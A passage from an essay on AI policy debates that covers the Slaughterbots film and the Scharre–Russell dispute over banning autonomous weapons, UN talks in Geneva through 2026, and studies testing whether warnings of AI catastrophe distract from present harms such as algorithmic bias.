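Musk was tweeting about superiority in AI generally. People often call competition for such superiority an "AI arms race", but they also use the term for competition in autonomous weapons and for developers who skip safety tests to finish first. The Asilomar principles had treated the last two separately. These differences matter in practice. Turkey, which few would count among the leading AI powers, already had a new attack drone in 2017 that later became central to the argument about autonomous weapons. A treaty on such weapons and an agreement between laboratories to test more carefully as they pursue superintelligence would each leave the other problem unsolved.

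In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) denies that there is an AI arms race. He accepts that military competition in AI is dangerous, since it could speed up warfare and cause humans to lose control. But he argues that believing in a race is dangerous too, because competitors who think they are in one may cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems. If he is right, Musk made the problem slightly worse by telling his followers that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a world war.

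Musk's defenders could reply that Putin had spoken first, and that governments would compete whether or not anyone tweeted about it. The evidence has also changed since 2021, at least for drones. Choussat, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety (2026), describes an arms race in the ordinary sense, in which better defences against drones have led armies to build drones that depend less on a human pilot. This makes Scharre's flat denial harder to apply to the weapons in *Slaughterbots*, though it doesn't refute him, because he was writing about military AI as a whole.

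### The founders' letter and the film

Musk was one of 116 founders of robotics and AI companies who published an open letter on 21 August 2017, two weeks before his tweets about a world war. The letter was addressed to the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts or bans certain weapons. Toby Walsh, the researcher who had complained of "stupid AI" in weapons, organised it. The founders warned that lethal autonomous weapons could bring a "third revolution in warfare" and that despots and terrorists might turn them on innocent people. A group of government experts was due to hold its first meeting on the subject that day, but the UN had cancelled it because some states had not paid their contributions. The founders urged governments to try harder in November. Headlines called the letter a demand for a ban, but the founders had only implored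 states to find some way of protecting people.

The experts did meet in Geneva in November, and *Slaughterbots* premiered there. The film opens with the head of an invented company, StratoEnergetics, launching a palm-sized drone that recognises and "kills" a mannequin on stage. He tells the audience that nuclear weapons are obsolete and that a $25 million order of drones would be enough to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones against politicians from one party in the US Congress and against student activists. At the end, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, tells viewers that the film shows what existing technologies could do if combined, and that there is still time to prevent it.

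Russell explained the film's origin to Crowder (2017) in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, published on 5 December. He and his colleagues had been failing to get their view of the danger across. A very senior Defense Department official had told them "with a straight face" that, according to his experts, autonomous weapons were not going to take over the world like Skynet, the computer system in the *Terminator* films. This reassurance didn't address Russell's worry, which was how people would use the weapons. Musk's tweet about an AI that launches a pre-emptive strike, posted two months before the premiere, probably didn't help people distinguish that worry from the fear of weapons acting on their own.

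Russell wrote a one-page outline, and the production company Space Digital turned it into a script that, he said, kept little of the outline. The company came up with the product launch. Matt Wood is credited as the writer, and Stewart Sugg directed. FLI funded the film once they had roughly agreed on the script. Every drone in the film is computer-generated, including the one in the executive's hand.

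The film reached far more people than the founders' letter could have. Crowder reported hundreds of thousands of YouTube views. Scharre put the count at more than 2 million by 22 December, and Blaxell (2022), in *Real Life Terminators*, put it at nearly 3.5 million in August 2022, so more than half of those views came in the first six weeks. Russell (2022) recalls in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that many of his AI colleagues mistook the film's product launch for a real one, and that images from the film gradually replaced Terminators in news stories. In Geneva, the Russian ambassador angrily asked why they were discussing science fiction, saying such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

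### Scharre's four objections

Scharre agreed with Russell that the technology existed. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, he granted that the film "works great" as propaganda but said it failed "miserably" as an argument for a ban. He wrote that the film assumes that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can mount large coordinated attacks. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) sides with him and quotes his verdict that these assumptions range from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful".

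Russell replied in the same magazine in January 2018 with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of FLI. They argued mainly that a few people can launch as many autonomous weapons as they own, because the weapons don't need human supervision. They still found it plausible that such weapons could become "scalable weapons of mass destruction". Russell had earlier told Crowder that once a machine can decide to kill, "you can have as much death as you want", just as Google can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because software repeats the work.

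Scharre doubted that governments would mass-produce such drones partly because he doubted they would want to use them for massacres, while Russell thought large numbers would be dangerous even if no government planned one. Governments have since built drones in large numbers. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, argues that cheap drones have transformed warfare through mass and expects their production to accelerate. Choussat attributes 80% of the casualties in Ukraine to drone strikes. But people still pilot most of the small drones there, with software at most taking over the final approach, because telling a camouflaged ally from an enemy remains too hard for a machine. *Drones* (2024), a blog post, concludes that the war had not yet produced slaughterbots but had made precision strikes 10 to 100 times cheaper. Scharre has been right about the purpose so far, since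 armies have built the drones as battlefield weapons. The need for pilots still limits how many they can use at once.

Scharre was most scornful of the film's treatment of defences. He wrote that every military technology has a countermeasure, and that something "as simple as chicken wire" could stop the film's drones. Russell had told Crowder a few weeks earlier that the executive on stage was of course a salesman, but that he himself knew of no effective countermeasure against a large swarm, although the Pentagon had been looking for one for more than a decade. Weaver (2017), in *'Slaughterbots' and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems*, worried more about defending towns than armies. Police cannot fire lasers or bullets over a crowded street, and he saw no serious research on defences that were cheap and safe enough for civilian use.

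Chicken wire has proved a better defence than one might expect. Ukrainians have hung miles of netting over their roads, and Choussat reports that up to 75% of some types of drone never reach their targets. The film's executive was wrong to call his product unstoppable, but enough drones get through to shape the war. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* recounts how 18 drones and seven cruise missiles overwhelmed Saudi Arabia's air defences in September 2019 and halved the country's output of oil and gas. Those drones were probably not fully autonomous either. Jamming, the main defence in Ukraine, breaks the link between a drone and its pilot or its satellite navigation, so its success is little evidence that a drone that needs neither could be stopped. And nobody has protected a whole city. Scharre's argument is more convincing for a prepared army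 at the front, and Weaver's for everybody else.

Scharre thought governments could keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, but he also wrote that nothing could keep the underlying technology from people who wanted to make crude versions, and he used this as an argument against a ban. Russell accepted that small groups would get some of the weapons. He told Crowder that an attacker with a few dozen drones might as well use human pilots, and that autonomy only becomes necessary with tens of thousands. He saw a treaty as a way to keep large quantities off the market.

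In his rejoinder, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre cited two recent attacks by small groups, one using 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and the other using three remote-controlled boats against a tanker in the Red Sea. He predicted more such attacks, larger and with more autonomy, but doubted that they would ever reach the scale of a weapon of mass destruction.

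His prediction has held up well. The 2019 attack on Saudi Arabia, claimed by Yemen's Houthi rebels, was larger and far more damaging than the two he had cited, but it still involved only 25 weapons. Control of military-grade drones looks less secure. Russell points to the Kargu, the Turkish drone from 2017, which appeared in Libya in 2020 despite a complete UN arms embargo. According to a UN report, retreating fighters there were "hunted down and remotely engaged". Russell reads this as an autonomous attack, although the words could also describe a remotely piloted one. In either case, the ambassador's figure of 25 or 30 years already looked far too long.

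Nobody has carried out a large coordinated attack of the kind in the film. Three years after its release, a sceptic in the forum discussion of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* observed that nobody was publicly developing such drones, which suggested that they were less easy or useful than campaigners believed. Another participant replied that nuclear war had not happened either, and pointed to the Kargu drone. According to the charity Founders Pledge, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that slaughterbots will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035 at 75%. That probability is frightening, but Scharre could accept it without changing his mind, because terrorist attacks have already killed that many people.

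Scharre wrote in his rejoinder that people who agree about what is technically possible can still disagree about what will happen, which has as much to do with politics and institutions as with engineering. The dispute over a ban is an example. Russell's model was the treaty on chemical weapons. He told Crowder that anyone can find the recipes but nobody mass-produces the weapons, and that other countries punish a government that uses even small amounts. He and his co-authors said that Scharre's doubts about a ban went against the historical record. The treaty is an encouraging precedent for Russell's side, but not a close one, because most armies could give up chemical weapons without losing much, whereas drones have become central to how they fight. Drones also have so many civilian uses that, as Choussat notes, there is no obvious point in their development at which to intervene.

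Scharre also doubted that a ban would cover the drones in the film, which select their victims carefully. Campaigners had long warned that autonomous weapons might mistake civilians for soldiers. Russell came to think this emphasis was a strategic mistake, because accuracy makes a weapon more dangerous in the hands of someone who wants to kill every member of an ethnic group. At a meeting that Tegmark convened in Boston in 2019, advocates and opponents of autonomous weapons discussed a compromise that would ban only small antipersonnel ones. The precedent was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles below 400 grams. The compromise would let the great powers keep their autonomous submarines and aircraft. Russell considered it better than nothing, but feared that it would concede the principle that machines may decide whom to kill.

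### Geneva, 2017 to 2026

At the expert meeting in November 2017, states agreed mainly to meet again. France and Germany proposed a political declaration that humans must keep meaningful control over lethal attacks, without much success, while the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, supported a ban. Since the CCW works by consensus, Russell considered even the agreement to continue a small victory. By 2022 he was blaming the United States and Russia together for blocking any discussion of binding law. The United States had offered a non-binding code of conduct instead.

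In the latest round of talks, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, states agreed to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons within two years, but left open whether those rules would be legally binding. According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), about 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. A diplomat from a country in favour called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse".

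ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed immediate negotiations on a rulebook, but the proposal failed. Tegmark complained that states had settled for talking "for the 14th year, while these weapons enable atrocities". Activists say that armed drones have already chosen and struck targets on their own in a few conflicts, though no army has yet deployed them widely. That leaves some time for a treaty, but Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil admitted that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

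Any one of the convention's 128 member states can still block an agreement. Russell suggested in 2022 that the matter would have to move to the UN General Assembly, which does not need unanimity, and some observers and former officers now want states to consider a process outside the convention. In December 2017, Russell put the odds of a ban within ten years at less than even. The new talks are due to run into 2028, so there will almost certainly be no ban within that period.

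## Present harms or future catastrophe: AI ethics and AI safety

Dan Weld signed the Asilomar Principles although he thought that one of them, Capability Caution, distracted people from nearer problems. He told the Future of Life Institute that job loss worried him much more than Skynet did. He was also more worried about a terrorist programming an AI system "to kill all Americans" than about a system "suddenly waking up" and deciding to do it. No terrorist could do that in 2017, so Weld's concerns included future dangers as well as present ones, but he thought the way people would use AI was a more urgent worry than AI itself.

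Roman Yampolskiy defended the same principle with a comparison to cryptography. But cryptographers plan for a fairly specific worst case, such as an attacker who knows everything about a system except its key, and they can often respond with a longer key, which takes little extra computation. Yampolskiy wanted people to prepare for AI that was "maximally capable", and nobody in 2017 knew how to do that. Employing a few dozen researchers to work on it would cost little. Weld's objection becomes serious if the preparation also takes up the time of lawmakers and the press.

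### Essays, talks and a few tweets

Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who later sat on an Asilomar panel, had made a similar complaint in June 2016. In her New York Times essay *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, she called Musk's and Bostrom's warnings "hand-wringing" that distracted from the sexism and racism already built into machine learning. She suggested that affluent white men might see an "apex predator" as the biggest threat, but "for those who already face marginalization or bias, the threats are here".

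Crawford made a more careful case that October with Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington. The two had helped to organise four White House workshops on AI. In *There is a blind spot in AI research* (2016), published in Nature, they complained that hospitals and courts were using AI without an agreed way to measure its lasting effects on people. They cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that software for predicting reoffending wrongly flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. They also cited a study of Chicago's computer-generated lists of people likely to be involved in a shooting. The lists made the police more likely to target those people but did not reduce crime.

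Crawford and Calo called thought experiments valuable but insufficient, and they did not ask anyone to stop thinking about superintelligence. They had the same complaint about the trolley problem, the puzzle about whom a runaway vehicle should kill, because it does not help a city choose between self-driving cars and public transport. They wanted researchers to study a system's effects on everyone it touches, starting before anyone has decided to build it.

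Musk's speech to the governors in July 2017 brought some of this criticism to Twitter, though mainly from people who built AI. François Chollet of Google tweeted the next day that AI "makes a few existing threats worse" and that it was unclear whether it created any new ones. Pedro Domingos tweeted a "sigh", according to Futurism's *AI Researchers Disagree With Elon Musk's Warnings About Artificial Intelligence*. Critics gave their longer objections to reporters. Etzioni called Musk's obsession with existential threats a distraction in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*. He had already complained to Inverse, when Musk had only six million followers, that each mention of *Terminator* made those followers lose sight of jobs and privacy. In Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk's Freak-Out Over Killer Robots Distracts from Our Real AI Problems*,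 Calo found it interesting to hear Musk talk about AI killing people "when a person died in a car he built that was self-driving". The fatal crash is a good example of the kind of risk that Calo thought Musk was neglecting.

The mathematician Cathy O'Neil published *Know Thy Futurist* in Boston Review on 4 October, according to *Essays* (2017) on her blog, mathbabe. She sorted futurists by whether they were worried about the future and whether they believed in a singularity, a point at which technology improves so fast that it transforms existence. She put Musk, with some hesitation, among the worried believers, and mentioned his recent "noise" about World War III. She placed herself among those who were worried but did not believe in a singularity, a group she described as mostly women, gay men and people of colour, with no money and little influence. She wrote that algorithms were already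 rejecting job applicants and persuading judges to pass longer sentences, and that the average person did not care whether such decisions came from a superintelligence or from "the not-so-intelligent Starbucks Scheduling System".

Scott Alexander replied five days later in Slate Star Codex's *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (2017). He objected that O'Neil had described what sort of people futurists were without giving any reason to think them wrong about the future. He added that the average person would notice a bad singularity, "Because you will be very, very dead." Both points are fair, but O'Neil had a stronger argument that Alexander did not answer. She quoted a calculation from Bostrom's institute in which cutting existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" was worth vastly more than a billion lives. Anyone who acted on that figure would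 spend no time on present harms such as biased sentencing software.

Crawford was meanwhile building an organisation, AI Now, with Meredith Whittaker of Google. Their symposium that year at the MIT Media Lab dealt with bias, policy and basic rights (AI Now, 2017). By November AI Now was a research institute at New York University. Rosenberg (2017), in *Why AI Is Still Waiting for Its Ethics Transplant*, praised its new report for avoiding the usual platitudes. The *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues) starts with labour and automation, then turns to bias, including the lack of diversity among AI researchers.

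In December Crawford gave a keynote at Neural Information Processing Systems, a technical conference that drew nearly 8,000 researchers. The talk was titled "The Trouble with Bias", according to Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*. WIRED's *Artificial Intelligence Seeks an Ethical Conscience* reports that one of her examples was Google's photo service, which had labelled some black people as gorillas, and that she called such cases "just the tip of the iceberg". In September the computer scientist Joanna Bryson had told a data conference that the main threat was people using AI to predict and manipulate one another, according to the summary of her talk in *The real project of AI ethics* (2017).

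Very little of this debate happened on Twitter. Chollet and Domingos reacted there and Crawford advertised her essay there, but the arguments appeared in magazines, interviews and lectures. The two hostile camps that people described after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had not yet formed. Crawford had spoken at Asilomar, and Weld had signed its principles. Etzioni and Crawford both spoke of distraction, but Etzioni ran an AI laboratory and thought Musk was misleading the public about the field, while Crawford thought the field needed more scrutiny.

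### The distraction argument

The critics' argument has roughly these steps:

1. Researchers, journalists, lawmakers and funders have limited attention and money.
2. Talk of AI catastrophe uses up some of both, which would otherwise go to the harms that AI is already causing.
3. Those harms are certain, and they fall mostly on people with little power.
4. Talk of AI catastrophe therefore does damage.

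In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) call the outcome "deferred justice", because fairness has to wait until somebody deals with the speculative risks.

Talk of catastrophe might be justified even if it draws attention away from present harms. If AI had a one in ten chance of killing everybody, some attention should shift to that risk from biased lending, even though borrowers would suffer. The objection that such talk is a distraction therefore depends on catastrophe being unlikely or work on it being useless. Weld said that the nearer problems were likely to be bigger, while O'Neil mostly assumed they were.

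People worried about AI safety answered that the two concerns go together. Alexander compared them to concerns about climate change, where some scientists study the flooding of whole cities and others study hurricanes and spreading deserts, but most people who care about one care about the other. As an example, he said that everyone at Asilomar had signed principles urging more work on problems such as algorithmic bias. The participants did discuss bias, but the word does not appear in the principles.

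Crawford and Calo give a better example of a shared cause. Researchers had trained a system to predict which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia, and it recommended sending patients with asthma home. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the hospital always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so few of them appeared in the records as needing further care. The system learned the pattern in its data correctly, but the doctors wanted to know something else. People who fear superintelligence worry about the same kind of gap between what a system learns to do and what its designers meant.

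Still, problems with the same cause can need different remedies. Crawford and Calo wanted to examine the hospital's guidelines and the insurance rules behind its records, which a better learning method would not change. In Chicago, the main question was whether the police should have such a list at all, and research on controlling superintelligence does little to answer it.

The safety side also replied that preparation takes time. Alexander thought some people should work on near-term problems while others laid the groundwork for later ones. In 2017, most AI leaders thought human-level AI was decades away, so it was easy to answer that the groundwork could wait. That answer is much harder to give now that even Zuckerberg says superintelligence is in sight.

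### Does talk of catastrophe use up attention?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument on individuals. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would not differ between groups. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how great their impact would be.

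The existential headlines did make people more worried about existential risk. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen, and mostly they did not:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
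| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 remains statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi correct for the number of tests they ran. The distraction argument predicts a fall, but the fall of 0.42 narrowly misses significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. It also did not recur in the larger third experiment, so it may well have been due to chance.

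Hoes announced on X that people consistently put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomes the finding but objects to the phrase, and says that if Hoes was biased at all, it was against the existential-risk side. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones but rated the impact of the two about equally. That is odd if they took "existential" literally, so the ratings may be a poor guide to how people weigh the dangers.

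A larger problem is that participants did not have to choose between dangers. They could rate every one highly, whereas an editor with one front page or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. Reading five headlines is also very different from following Musk for years. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes herself concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise chatbots, takes the experiments as evidence that such discussion does not distract individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

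A small study of tweets is closer to the setting of the 2017 debate. For *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2020), Krafft, Young and colleagues collected 300 tweets containing "AI" or "artificial intelligence" over three weeks in April and May 2019. Only 172 were about artificial intelligence, since the search also caught tweets about other subjects, such as the basketball player Allen Iverson. One researcher sorted the tweets by hand and another checked a random sample. Eight were about existential risk, six about economic inequality, and seven about oppression and discrimination.

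Existential risk had clearly not displaced the other subjects on Twitter. With so few tweets, its true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 9%, so the count cannot establish which subject was most common. The count gives an unread tweet the same weight as one from Musk, which may help explain why Neri and Cozman, who studied the image of AI risk rather than AI tweets in general, found existential risk so prominent. The count also cannot show how many people would have tweeted about discrimination if nobody had been talking about extinction.

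Krafft and colleagues suggest one way that distraction from present harms could affect the law. More than half of the definitions they found in policy documents compared AI with human thought or behaviour, while most AI researchers preferred definitions about reasoning correctly or achieving a goal. In earlier work, some of the same researchers had found that city employees did not count automated licence plate readers as AI, though 80% of the AI researchers they surveyed did. If officials picture AI as a humanlike machine, a law on AI may not cover software that the police already use. O'Neil had similarly complained that Yann LeCun avoided talking about present harms by separating "AI" from mere "algorithms". Krafft and colleagues warned of this danger but did not identify a law that had failed in this way.

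Judging whether warnings about extinction drew policy and funding away from present harms requires direct evidence about both. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 followed months of prominent warnings about extinction, yet it also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $0.57 million over five years in 2021. Neither example suggests that present harms were being neglected, but one order and one grantee are limited evidence, and the order and the larger grant came six years after Musk's speech. It is also hard to know where money would otherwise have gone. Alexander mentions a Bitcoin entrepreneur who gave $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and research on algorithmic bias does not seem the most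 likely alternative use for that money.

### Two fields that seldom meet

By 2026, AI ethics and AI safety had become separate research fields whose members mostly ignored each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field. They used a language model to score how far each paper discussed the other field and combined the two sets of concerns, then checked every paper that the model placed in one of the rarer categories. They found that 95.4% of the papers did not seriously engage with the other field, and only 32 attacked it outright. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to do so, but only 1.5% of them did.

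Roytburg and Miller found a similar gap in who works with whom. They calculated that 83.1% of collaborations in 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 stayed within one field. But about half of the authors with two or more papers had used vocabulary from both fields. Working separately also doesn't mean that the fields take resources from each other, since someone who studies how to stop hackers tampering with a model's training data might never have worked on discrimination anyway.

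AI ethics and AI safety researchers who engage with each other's field often discuss value alignment. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that methods for teaching a system what people want appear in about a quarter of the papers that bring the fields together, more than a third of those that attack the other side, and a tenth of the rest. Some of these researchers use the methods to ask whose values a system should follow. Others doubt that anyone can combine the values of people who disagree into a single target.
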